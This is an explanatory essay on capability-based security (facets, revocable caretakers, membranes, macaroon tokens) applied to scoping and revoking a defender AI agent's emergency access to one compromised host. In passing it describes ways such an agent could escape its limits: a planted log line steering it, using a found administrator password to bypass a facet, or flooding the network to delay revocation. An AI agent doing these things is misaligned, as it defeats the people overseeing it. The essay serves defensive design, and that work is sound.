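# Attenuated delegation and narrowly scoped emergency grants in capability-based security

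## Roles, permissions and capabilities

Capability-based security is a way of controlling what people and programs can do on a computer system. Most systems identify a user at sign-in and then look up what that user may do. In a capability system, a program holds references to particular things, such as a file, a database or a machine, and each reference carries the right to use that one thing in stated ways. The holder can pass a reference, or a weaker version of it, to another program. Operating-system designers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. It now bears on how much authority to give an AI agent that is defending a computer network during an attack, and how to be sure that the authority ends with the emergency.

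### Lists and tickets

A shared computer needs some record of who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, give the example of an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply. A boarding agent can also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management. Both kinds of agent are principals. A principal is a person, program or AI agent that can receive rights and act on them, and Saltzer and Schroeder also treat it as the entity accountable for whatever its programs do.

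A system can record access rights with the resources or with the principals. It can attach an access-control list to each resource, naming the principals who may use it, and check every request against the list. Or it can give each principal a set of unforgeable tickets, one for each resource the principal may use, and check only that the ticket fits the resource, as a lock checks a key. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a ticket a capability.

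Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that run many users' work at once. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers, describes the design. Every running program has a list of capabilities, each of which identifies an object and the operations permitted on it, such as reading without writing. When one program starts another in a protected area of its own, the new program's list is empty. The parent can copy capabilities into that list, with whatever access rights it specifies, but it cannot copy anything that its own list lacks. Delegation is passing authority to another principal in this way. Attenuation is passing on a narrower right than one holds, in a way that the recipient cannot reverse.

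Permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and in each cell what that principal may do to that resource. An access-control list is then a column and a set of capabilities is a row, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two are not equivalent, because the table leaves out how its entries change. A list has to refer to principals by name, and somebody has to keep the names current, which is practical only if principals are few and long-lived. Systems built on lists therefore tend to treat everything that runs under one user account as a single principal; Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of none that gave each running program its own entry. A capability stays with its holder, so a program that exists for half an hour can have its own small set of rights without anyone editing the list on each resource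 it uses. This favors capabilities for a grant meant to cover one task.

Saltzer and Schroeder saw a weakness in ticket-based systems. A guard that checks only the ticket does not check how the holder got it, so it is harder to say who is accountable. Most of the systems they surveyed combined lists with tickets. They checked people against a list at sign-in and issued them temporary tickets, which a second mechanism then accepted. An emergency grant, meaning temporary extra authority to handle an incident, looks much like one of those tickets.

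Neither a list of names nor a plain ticket specifies the circumstances in which access is allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an owner who wants to allow access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or to allow changes only if two users agree. Standard controls could not express such rules, so the owner had to write a program through which users accessed the file. Some modern tokens include such conditions, called caveats.

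### Roles and ambient authority

Administrators who manage thousands of people and resources rarely grant permissions one at a time. Instead, they assign roles, which are named bundles of permissions. Whoever holds a role has every permission in it. Microsoft Entra ID, a service that handles sign-in and access for organizations, has many built-in roles, each with a fixed set of permissions. The broadest of the common ones, Global Administrator, gives access to all administrative features.

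Because roles bundle permissions, a grant can be no smaller than the smallest available role that includes the needed permission. Microsoft's table of the least privileged role for each administrative task lists Global Administrator for managing restrictions on collaboration with outside organizations. An organization can define custom roles, but it has to do so before an emergency.

A role also affects every program that runs under it. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A Unix program asks to open a file by supplying only the file's name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses Solitaire as an example. The game needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score, but it runs with all of the player's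 authority, so it could search the player's email and sell what it found without breaking any rule of the operating system. Ambient authority also allows confused deputy attacks, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate rights for a person who lacks them.

Their other example is a pair of Unix commands with the same result. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names and must open the files itself with the user's rights. Since the user might have typed any name, the program must be able to open any file that the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes the program two open file descriptors. The program still runs with all of the user's authority, but it could do this job with only the descriptors, which behave very nearly as capabilities do.

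### Least privilege and least authority

Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Under it, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse.

Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether "privilege" in the principle of least privilege meant permission or authority. They used permission for what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach, and authority for every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. Suppose Alice may read the file of accounts on a Unix system and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but still lacks permission. Least authority limits a component to the effects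 its job requires, so applying it means taking Alice's messages into account, which least permission would not require.

Authority is harder to determine than permission. An analyst can assume that every program in the chain is hostile and count everything the arrangement of permissions makes possible, which gives a safe bound but often one too large to be useful. The analyst can get a tighter bound by considering how particular programs behave, such as a log viewer that displays only one machine's records, but that bound is reliable only if the analyst understands the program's behavior correctly.

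The two copying commands also show that the least authority a program needs depends on its design. Because of how `cp` receives its instructions, its least authority is everything the user can do to the file system, and an administrator cannot reduce it. For this reason Google, in its book on secure and reliable systems, advises engineers to build small interfaces that each do one thing and to avoid open-ended interactive ones. An administrator can grant the use of a command that isolates one machine, but it is much harder to grant only part of what an open session on the whole network's controller allows.

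### Break-glass access

Organizations commonly relax least privilege in emergencies through break-glass access, an exceptional path to high privilege whose use they log for later review. Microsoft's instructions for Entra ID describe the usual arrangement. The organization creates two or more accounts, preferably not tied to individual employees. It gives each one the Global Administrator role permanently, so that no activation step can fail when the account is needed, and exempts them from any policy that might block a sign-in. The accounts normally go unused, and the organization keeps their credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds that reaching the credentials should take more than one person. Any sign-in triggers an alert, and a review team then reads the logs to decide whether it was a drill, a real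 emergency or misuse, and whether the user's actions were appropriate.

These controls govern who can open the account and ensure that someone notices when it is opened, but they don't limit what the account can do after that.

Emergency access is this broad because nobody can predict which powers a repair will require. Microsoft's list of emergencies includes a failed identity provider, a phone outage that stops administrators from completing their sign-in checks, the departure of the last person with the top role, and natural disaster. Most of these are lockouts, in which administrators have lost their ordinary powers and need them back.

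An intrusion is a different sort of emergency because administrators can usually still sign in. For most incidents, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a form of role elevation, which means temporarily giving a principal a broader role. In AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access*, the responder requests the role, an approver agrees, and the responder receives temporary credentials. AWS's guidance reserves break-glass accounts for cases in which the sign-in system has failed or come under attack.

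AWS does want these roles to be narrow. It suggests that a company rehearse each of its response plans, or playbooks, in a test account with full administrator rights, record the actions used, and write a policy that allows only those actions. On the same page, it advises prompt attention to alerts about the roles because they are "likely to have a high level of access." A role limited to the necessary actions can still have broad access. One derived from a ransomware playbook, for example, has to work for any ransomware incident, so it must cover every machine on which such an incident could occur.

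Other guidance does not limit emergency access to narrow permissions. AWS's *Break glass access* recommends that a user with an administrative role in the affected account carry out the remediation. For Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, AWS describes removing the standing cluster-administrator permission from the identity that created the cluster and restoring it in an emergency.

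Two other pressures also make emergency roles broader. First, AWS warns against editing permissions by hand during an incident, because this makes it unclear what access people had and risks leaving the extra rights in place afterwards. The warning is sound, but it favors roles written in advance, with extra permissions for incidents nobody has foreseen. Second, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism that wrongly refuses access gets noticed quickly, while one that wrongly allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. They took this as an argument for refusing by default, and in ordinary times it is a good one. But while data is being stolen, a wrong refusal is the more harmful mistake, and whoever designs the emergency role will remember the last one and add permissions to avoid another.

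### Host pay-7

In an invented example, an alert at 02:00 shows that pay-7, a host (one computer on a company's network) that runs a payments service, is sending data to an unknown address. The company has a defender AI, an AI agent that detects, investigates or contains attacks on computer systems. To deal with the alert, the agent needs the rights to read pay-7's logs, isolate pay-7 and revoke one service key, all for 30 minutes. Isolating pay-7 means cutting its network connections while leaving it running for investigators to examine. The service key is the credential the payments service uses to identify itself to other systems.

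The engineer on call could make the agent an administrator instead, and the job would get done. What the role adds to the three rights varies from platform to platform, but a full administrator can typically also:

- read the logs and stored data of every other host, including customer records, and delete logs as well as read them;
- isolate, shut down or erase any machine the company owns;
- revoke every other key, and issue new ones;
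- create user accounts and reset the passwords of staff, powers that Microsoft lists among those its Entra roles convey;
- change who holds which rights. Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting with which a Global Administrator acquires the power to assign roles in every subscription that the organization has on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform;
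- switch off the alerts and logging that are supposed to record how the role was used.

The power to assign roles is the permission that most undermines a temporary grant. If the agent makes a mistake with it at 02:10, or an intruder has gained influence over the agent by then, the result can be a second administrator account that still works long after the company withdraws the first at 02:30.

The three rights are tiny as permissions compared with that list, but somewhat larger as authority, because isolating pay-7 stops any payments that pass through it, and revoking the key stops any other program that shares it.

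Whether the company should prefer the small grant to the large one depends on two things. The first is whether the company can express a grant with exactly these limits (three actions, one host, one key, 30 minutes) and enforce it through a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that checks every request against the authority granted. The second is whether that grant is enough to do the job, since the intruder may have reached pay-7 from another machine and may already have moved on to a third.

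## Object capabilities: handing over a reference instead of a role

An agent with an administrator role can act on any machine it can name. In an object-capability system, a program can affect only things it holds a reference to, so knowing a machine's name isn't enough. To let the agent isolate pay-7, the engineer hands it an object that isolates pay-7. She doesn't have to exclude the company's other machines, because the agent has no way to reach them.

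### How references spread

The object-capability model borrows from object-oriented programming, in which a running system consists of objects that send each other messages. An object combines code with private state, which holds references to other objects. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) defines a reference as an inseparable combination of an object's identity, the permission to use it and the means of using it. Files, running programs and a person's command shell all count as objects. A capability is a reference to anything except plain data. The rules don't cover plain data because a program that can work out a number already has it, so nobody can guard it.

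Ordinary programming languages come close to this model but have gaps. C++ allows a program to turn a number into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. In Java, two objects can exchange references through a shared global variable even if neither holds a reference to the other. Once a language removes such features, a program can obtain a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: the program already held the reference when the system started.
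- Parenthood: the program creates an object, and at that moment it alone holds a reference to it.
- Endowment: a program that holds a reference creates another program and puts the reference into its starting state.
- Introduction: a program that holds references to two others sends one of them a message containing its reference to the other.

A grant for pay-7 can involve all four ways of obtaining a reference. The on-call engineer's console has held references to every host since the company installed it (initial conditions). At 02:00 the console creates an object that can only isolate pay-7 (parenthood). It starts the defender AI with a reference to that object (endowment). A few minutes later the AI sends the reference to a scheduling program, which will isolate the host once the current batch of payments clears (introduction).

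The agent can delegate to the scheduler only if the console gave it a reference to the scheduler as well as to the isolating object. Neither program can get a reference to a host called pay-8 from the other, since neither has one. Miller's phrase for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity." If no chain of references joins two groups of programs, neither group can create one.

### Building the grant

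The console's own reference to pay-7 leads to a powerful object, with operations to isolate the host, restart it, erase it and open its logs. A facet is a smaller object that stands in front of a powerful one and offers only some of its operations:

```
function isolateOnly(host):
    return object with
        isolate():
            host.isolate()
            return "done"
```

The facet keeps `host` in its private state. The agent can send the facet a message but cannot look inside it, so it cannot reach the full object through the facet. A request to erase pay-7 fails because the facet has no such operation. With five lines of code, the console has created an attenuated right without any list of permissions.

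Van Cutsem's 2026 lecture slides, *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, also split access to a log between two pieces of outside code, giving one only the function that writes to the log and the other only the function that reads it. The slides show that in ordinary JavaScript, the code with read access could still empty the log by altering the list that the read function returned, replace the language's built-in function for adding to a list with one that records nothing, or open the computer's files directly. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, blocks the last two by freezing the built-in objects and starting each module without access to files or other powerful services. The programmer still has to prevent the first by returning a copy of the list.

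Facets limit an agent only if it has no other way to act. For example, a defender AI that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file can use it to bypass the facet.

The facet also has no end date. In the plain model a reference gives full and permanent use of whatever it points to. To make the grant temporary, the console can put a second object in front of the facet, a revocable forwarder. David Redell described this pattern in 1974, and it is usually called the caretaker:

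```
function caretaker(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = object that, on any message m:
        if enabled: return target.m
        else: fail("withdrawn")
    gate = object with
        withdraw(): enabled = false
    return forwarder, gate

grant, gate = caretaker(isolateOnly(pay7))
start agent with grant
...
gate.withdraw()
```

The console keeps the gate and gives the agent the forwarder. If the agent has passed the forwarder on to the scheduler, one call to `withdraw()` cuts off both the agent and the scheduler, because they hold the same object.

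The gate in Miller's thesis can switch access back on, but the caretaker that Miller and Shapiro published three years earlier cannot, because it discards its reference to the target. The earlier design suits an emergency grant better, since someone who takes control of the gate after revocation cannot use it to restore access.

### Why some grants need a membrane

The agent must also read pay-7's logs, and a caretaker may not be enough to limit that access. Suppose the host's `openLog()` operation returns a log reader object, which the forwarder passes directly to the agent. After the console withdraws the forwarder at 02:30, the agent can keep reading the logs through that object. If the reader also has an operation that returns its host, a convenience common in software libraries, the agent can obtain pay-7's full control object and erase the machine.

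A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a forwarder of its own. One switch controls all of them:

```
function membrane(target):
    enabled = true
    function wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return object that, on any message m(args):
            if not enabled: fail("withdrawn")
            return wrap(x.m(wrap each of args))
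    gate = object with
        withdraw(): enabled = false
    return wrap(target), gate
```

The membrane wraps arguments as well as results because the agent might give the host a callback object, and the host might pass a reference to itself when it calls that object. Text and numbers cross unwrapped because nothing can take back a log line that the agent has already read.

This simple membrane makes access temporary but not narrower. Until 02:30, the agent could still get the log reader's host as a wrapped object and use it to erase pay-7. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, describe a membrane that also filters, so that anything reached through a read-only reference is itself read-only.

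A designer who controls the host software can often avoid needing a membrane by writing a facet that returns the log as text. `isolateOnly` doesn't need one either, because it returns only a word. Membranes are more useful with a vendor's software, which may return objects in places that nobody at the company has checked.

### The compiler and the billing file

The strongest practical argument for references over names comes from a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account of it in *The Confused Deputy* "nearly true." Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. To let the compiler record statistics on its own use in a file there called STAT, the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, including BILL, the billing records.

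People who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One of them typed the name of the billing file, BILL. When the compiler asked to open it for writing, the operating system found that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a right to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission.

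Tymshare then added a way for a program to specify whether it was acting on its own authority or its user's. Some programs soon needed more than two choices, and not all authority concerned files. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

In a capability system, the company gives the compiler a capability to STAT when it installs the compiler. A user who wants debugging output passes a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to BILL has no capability to write to it that they could pass, so the compiler doesn't need a permission check, which a programmer could forget to include.

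Miller and colleagues separate two conditions. The first is that programs have no ambient authority and must choose which right to use. This makes careful programs possible but does not guarantee them, because a compiler that tried every key it held until one opened BILL would repeat the accident. The second is that identifying a resource and holding the right to use it are inseparable. Under this condition, nobody can cause the accident by naming a file they have no right to, because a name alone has no effect.

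The same reasoning applies to the defender AI. Suppose an intruder who controls pay-7 writes a line into its log claiming that pay-8 is also infected and must be isolated at once. An agent with an administrator role could be tricked into isolating pay-8, since it needs only the machine's name. An agent that holds only a facet for pay-7 has no way to isolate pay-8, even if it accepts the claim. The facet gives less protection to pay-7 itself, since a planted line could still persuade the agent to isolate that host at a bad moment.

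Designers can also lose the benefit by accident. If the agent's tool is a function such as `isolate(hostname)` that runs with the company's credentials, it has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, whatever system it is built on.

### Three claims against capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished*, the source of the earlier argument about principals and lists, answers three claims that had put designers off capabilities: that they are merely access-control lists in another form, that a capability system cannot stop rights from spreading, and that it cannot revoke them.

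Besides their point about changing tables, Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent because they point in opposite directions. An access-control list points from the resource to principals, so a program must identify the resource separately, usually by a shared name that carries no right to use it. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. No system of lists can do both, so their reply is conclusive on this point.

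The paper's other contrasts are weaker because they depend on how people have built list systems. The paper says that lists lack separate rights for each running program only "in practice," and acknowledges that Butler Lampson, who introduced the table of permissions, had suggested that its rows could be individual processes. It also observes that whoever can change one entry on a resource's list can usually change the whole list. To grant the agent access to pay-7 at 02:00, the engineer would need that broad power, whereas in a capability system she needs only the right she is passing on.

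In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that nothing stops a right from spreading if anyone who holds it can pass it on. He imagined a system with two levels of secrecy, where high-level programs may read low-level storage but never write to it, so that secrets cannot flow down. A low-level program saves its own capability to write to low-level storage in that same storage. A high-level program can then read the capability and use it to write secrets where low-level programs can read them.

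Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if a program that can read data from a place can also pick up capabilities there. Most capability systems separate the two, so permission to read data does not let a program obtain capabilities. Together with the rule on introduction, this separation lets a designer confine a group of programs by giving them no references that lead outside. Boebert later described his paper as an offhand remark.

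Boebert's argument does hold wherever a capability is just a string of characters. Stefan and Mitchell showed this on Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file system whose capabilities are random strings. Its designers had claimed that a user with read-only access to a directory could get only read-only access to its contents. But an accomplice with full access can save the directory's read-write string in a file inside it, and the reader can then copy the string and gain write access. Stefan and Mitchell confirmed this on the system's public test network. An agent can likewise paste a string it holds into a message, so the reply to Boebert does not cover the tokens that services exchange over the internet.

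The reply has two more limits. Miller leaves out covert channels, in which a program signals through a side effect such as how long it takes to respond. The method also confines only programs whose starting connections the customer controls. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a customer buys a calculator program from a manufacturer she does not trust. If she receives the code and starts it herself, with only the references she chooses, she knows it cannot send her figures to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers her a calculator that is already running, she cannot know what else it has access to. A company that rents its defender AI as a hosted service has the same problem.

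The claim that nobody can revoke a capability is correct in a narrow sense, as Miller and colleagues admit. After the console closes the gate, the agent still holds its forwarder, which no longer does anything. In practice that is enough, but the grantor has to plan for it, because if the console had handed over the raw reference to pay-7, it would have no gate to close. Forwarders also add a step to each call, although KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, reduce the overhead by remembering where each chain of forwarders leads.

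Forwarders can also make access records incomplete, which is a less obvious problem. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed that security officers should be able to list everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Such a list for pay-7's control object would omit the agent, which has permission to use only the forwarder. Miller notes that this can happen without carelessness or malice. In this case, it happens because the console followed good practice.

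### What a recipient can cause

An audit therefore has to consider authority as well as permission. Miller expresses the two bounds on authority described earlier as a formula. Let EA be the set of accesses that programs will eventually bring about, which nobody can calculate in general. TA is the bound that assumes every program is hostile, and BA is the one that relies on the known behavior of some of them:

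EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

An access missing from BA or TA cannot appear in EA, but one that appears in either might not. The list of current permissions is much easier to read, but an access missing from it may still be possible, since authority can exceed permission.

The agent has no permission to erase pay-7, but that doesn't settle whether it can cause the erasure through other objects. The references alone show that the agent can reach the forwarder, the forwarder can reach the facet, and the facet can reach pay-7's full control object, so the answer under TA is "perhaps." The code shows that the facet sends the host only one message and returns only one word, so the answer under BA is "no."

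That answer depends entirely on a dozen lines of code, which is a good reason to keep them short and a reason not to use an AI model as the intermediary. If the defender AI held the full control object and were supposed to pass narrower tasks to other agents, nobody could predict its behavior by reading its code, and the analyst would have to fall back on TA.

Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem, the safety question of whether a given right can ever reach a program that lacks it. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modeled a system as a table of permissions and a set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if so, adds or deletes rights or creates or removes rows and columns. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it.

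They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible set of commands. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cells of the table stand for squares of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols on them, and each command carries out one step. The right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided safety could therefore also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

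This result shows that designers can easily choose rules that defeat analysis. Miller complains that people often misread it as a proof that nobody can analyze access control, and he cites at least three systems whose rules can be analyzed. The best known is the take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder analyzed in 1976. It represents programs as points and rights as arrows between them. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and a program with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own.

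If every point in the diagram is an active program and all of them cooperate, a program can acquire a right exactly when some program already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects the two. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

For the pay-7 grant, the calculation is quick but not very informative. Because the console has to be able to communicate with the agent, a test that assumes everyone cooperates will show that the agent could obtain anything the console has. Designers get a useful answer only by examining how the intermediaries behave.

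### Testing the patterns

Stefan and Mitchell examined this behavior by writing small models of the patterns for Murϕ, a program that works through every state a model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. They ran each model in a sequential setting, with one message at a time, and in a concurrent setting, with several messages in transit at once, as on a network.

The membrane's wrapping held in both settings. The caretaker held in the sequential setting and failed in the concurrent one:

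1. The agent sends a request to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder asks the switch whether access is enabled, and the answer is yes.
3. The console switches access off and receives confirmation.
4. The forwarder, still relying on the earlier answer, sends the request to the target.

At pay-7, the engineer would see that access had ended and then see the host go offline. Stefan and Mitchell reproduced the failure in E, a capability language, with the parts running as three separate processes. In their repair, one object both holds the switch and sends the request, so nothing can happen between the check and the action. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version without finding a violation.

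The repair leaves another weakness. An agent that can slow down the network, for example by flooding it with messages, can delay the console's order to withdraw access and keep working in the meantime. Stefan and Mitchell propose combining the console's role in withdrawal with the gate, so that the order doesn't have to cross the network.

They also found a fault in the sealer, a pattern that puts a reference in a sealed box so that an untrusted program can carry it to someone with the matching unsealer. When programs ran concurrently, an attacker who submitted a fake box while another program was using the real one received the real one's contents. The boxes pass their contents through a shared slot, and the unsealer did not check which box had filled it. Checking the box's identity fixed this.

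These results apply to small models with a fixed set of objects, none of which can create new ones, so they are weak evidence about a large program that combines the patterns. But the failures are credible, because Toby Murray had already found the same faults in the caretaker and the sealer with a different tool, and Stefan and Mitchell reproduced both in working code.

### Systems that use capabilities

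Hardy's company, Key Logic, built KeyKOS on these principles after the Tymshare episode. Its designers feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but according to Hardy, their systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones based on access control lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. EROS followed KeyKOS, and in 2000 Jonathan Shapiro and Sam Weber published a formal verification of its method of confining programs. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest.

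seL4 is an actively maintained operating system kernel. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Capsicum brings capabilities to FreeBSD, a widely used Unix system. A program can enter a mode where it can no longer open files by name and must work with the file descriptors it has, much as the `cat` command could. CHERI implements capabilities in the processor. Each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach, and the hardware rejects forged pointers. Arm built a prototype CHERI chip, Morello, and began supplying test boards in 2022.

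The patterns have perhaps spread furthest in JavaScript, where developers assemble applications from hundreds of packages written by strangers. Van Cutsem lists Firefox, which uses membranes to separate websites from the browser's privileged code, and MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that isolates its plugins. JavaScript still has no standard way to isolate a module, so both rely on added tools.

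All of these systems enforce references within a single computer or program. The defender AI and pay-7's controls will probably be on different machines, in which case the controls need a way to check that a reference arriving over a network is genuine. E did this with cryptography, and Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that its guarantees between machines are somewhat weaker than those within one.

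## Macaroons and other tokens that the holder can narrow

A machine receives only a string of bits from another machine, and anyone can send any string. For the defender AI to isolate pay-7 through a service on another machine, the console has to give it a string that the service will recognize as genuine and that the AI cannot alter to cover pay-8.

Cookies and most access tokens on the web are secret strings that a service issues and later recognizes. They are bearer tokens, so they work for whoever holds them, and every copy carries the full rights of the original. A holder who wants to delegate only some of those rights has to forward each of the recipient's requests, as the caretaker does, or ask the service to issue a weaker token.

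*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that its holder can weaken by adding caveats, without contacting anyone. The token then authorizes a request only if the request satisfies every caveat.

### Building the token for pay-7

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can check a message by recomputing its code. Nobody can produce the right code for a new message without the key, or work out the key from a code. In a macaroon, the code from each step becomes the key for the next.

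Suppose the company runs a control service that can isolate any of its hosts, read their logs and revoke service keys. The control service keeps a secret root key, K. To start a grant, it picks an identifier, "grant-17", and computes a first code from it. The control service or the console then adds three caveats:

```
sig0 = HMAC(K, "grant-17")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "host = pay-7")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "operation is isolate or read-logs")
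sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "time < 02:30")
```

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats as readable text, and only the last code, sig3. It attaches all of this to each request, and the control service repeats the calculation:

```
function verify(macaroon, request):
    sig = HMAC(K, macaroon.identifier)
    for each caveat c in macaroon:
        if c is false of request: refuse
        sig = HMAC(sig, c)
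    accept only if sig = macaroon.signature
```

The control service accepts a request at 02:06 to isolate pay-7. It rejects a request to isolate pay-8 because of the host caveat, and any request after 02:30 by its own clock because of the time caveat. The service needs no record of the agent or of who gave the agent the token.

The grant should also include the right to revoke one service key. This macaroon cannot convey that right, because every caveat must hold and "host = pay-7" is false for a request about a key. The company could issue a second macaroon for the key, or write a single caveat that lists the allowed pairs of operation and resource. Either works, because Birgisson and colleagues leave the meaning of most caveats to the service that checks them.

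### Why a caveat cannot come off

To drop the time limit, the agent would need sig2, but it has only sig3 and cannot compute sig2 from it because HMAC is one-way. To change "pay-7" to "pay-8", it would need sig0, which is two steps before sig2.

Adding a caveat is easy, because sig3 is the only key that the next step requires:

```
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "operation is isolate")
sig5 = HMAC(sig4, "time < 02:10")
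```

The agent can send the scheduler a macaroon that ends in sig5 without involving the console or the control service. The scheduler can then isolate pay-7 until 02:10 but cannot read its logs. A holder who adds a looser caveat, such as "time < 04:00", gains no extra time because the 02:30 caveat still applies.

The narrowing binds the scheduler because the scheduler never receives sig3. The agent keeps sig3 and its wider rights. If the agent sends both codes by mistake, the scheduler gets the wider rights too, and if a log file records sig3, so does anyone who reads the log. Each holder must therefore pass on only the newest code.

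A macaroon is a string of characters, so a holder can copy it to anyone, as with the strings in Tahoe-LAFS. Birgisson and colleagues address this with caveats about context. A macaroon can require that requests come from a particular network address, or over a connection that uses a particular cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. They call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because holding one is necessary but not sufficient for access. The protection depends on what the checking service can observe, and an intruder who controls the agent's machine will send requests from the right address.

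### An engineer's approval as a caveat

The control service can judge the host, the operation and the time for itself. A third-party caveat instead requires proof from another service. Suppose the on-call engineer must approve the isolation of pay-7, and the company runs an approval service that puts the question to her phone. Before giving the agent its macaroon, the console creates a fresh random key, R, and adds one more caveat:

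```
for_approver = encrypt(A, [R, "on-call engineer approves isolating pay-7"])
for_verifier = encrypt(sig3, R)
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, [for_verifier, for_approver])
```

A is a key that the console shares with the approval service. The macaroon now contains two encrypted copies of R. The approval service can decrypt the copy encrypted with A, and the control service can decrypt the other because it can recompute sig3. The agent receives only sig4 and can decrypt neither.

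1. The agent sends `for_approver` to the approval service.
2. The approval service decrypts it, reads the condition and asks the engineer.
3. If she agrees, the approval service uses R as the root key of a second macaroon, called a discharge. It can add caveats of its own, such as a time limit of 02:12 on the approval.
4. The agent mixes the discharge's final code with sig4 through a one-way function and sends both macaroons to the control service.
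5. The control service recomputes sig3, decrypts R, and uses it to check the discharge as it would any other macaroon.

The agent mixes the two codes so that the discharge is valid only alongside the macaroon it came with. Otherwise, if a fake control service tricked the agent into sending it the discharge, the service could use the engineer's approval to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own.

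Every use of the macaroon requires the approval, even reading logs, so the company would do better to issue the isolation right separately. The agent could then start reading logs at 02:00 and wait only for permission to isolate.

The control service never contacts the approval service and cannot read the condition, so it does not learn who approved. Birgisson and colleagues say this improves privacy, but in a review of the incident the company would have to identify the approver from the approval service's own records.

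Whoever adds a third-party caveat also knows R, and could make the discharge without asking anyone. This is harmless when the console adds the caveat, because the company already trusts the console to issue grants. But if the agent adds an approval caveat to a macaroon for the scheduler, the caveat restrains the scheduler but not the agent.

In 2013 Adriana López-Alt proved the security of three versions of the macaroon construction. She also showed that the encryption in third-party caveats must detect tampering as well as hide the contents.

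### What the prototype measured

Birgisson and colleagues compared the speed of HMAC with that of public-key cryptography, which uses a private key to sign a message and a public key to check the signature. On a 2.33 GHz server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 458 microseconds. Creating a new RSA key pair took 54,000 microseconds, so one processor core could create at most 18 pairs a second.

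Their Python prototype took 16 microseconds to mint a macaroon, 55 to add a caveat and 96 to verify one. In a browser, adding a caveat took 295 microseconds and verifying took 359. Most of that time went into handling the surrounding data rather than computing authentication codes.

They also built an image-sharing website on a local network. Checking a macaroon with four caveats added 0.47 milliseconds on average to each request. A third-party caveat that required proof of login from another frame in the user's browser added about 3 milliseconds. A separate image editor could get a macaroon in 5 milliseconds that covered a single picture and was valid for a few seconds.

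They contrast the editor with one that uses OAuth, the framework that most websites use to issue access tokens. Following OAuth strictly would send the browser through a series of redirects for every image, so developers would more likely give the editor one token for all of the user's photos, lasting an hour or more. The paper does not measure this, but it is plausible, and it is a good reason to care about microseconds, because people issue broad grants when narrow ones are slow to issue.

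These figures measure the speed of one team's prototype, not whether people write the right caveats. That speed hardly matters in an emergency, because approval has to wait until the engineer answers her phone.

### Who can check a macaroon

The control service verifies a macaroon with the same root key used to create it, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge is an important weakness. Anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, so the key cannot be shared widely, and in practice only the service that minted a macaroon can verify it.

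In practice, logs, host isolation and service keys probably belong to three different systems. Each could have its own root key, and the agent would then carry three macaroons. If the systems shared one root key, an intruder who broke into the log store could issue a token to isolate every host.

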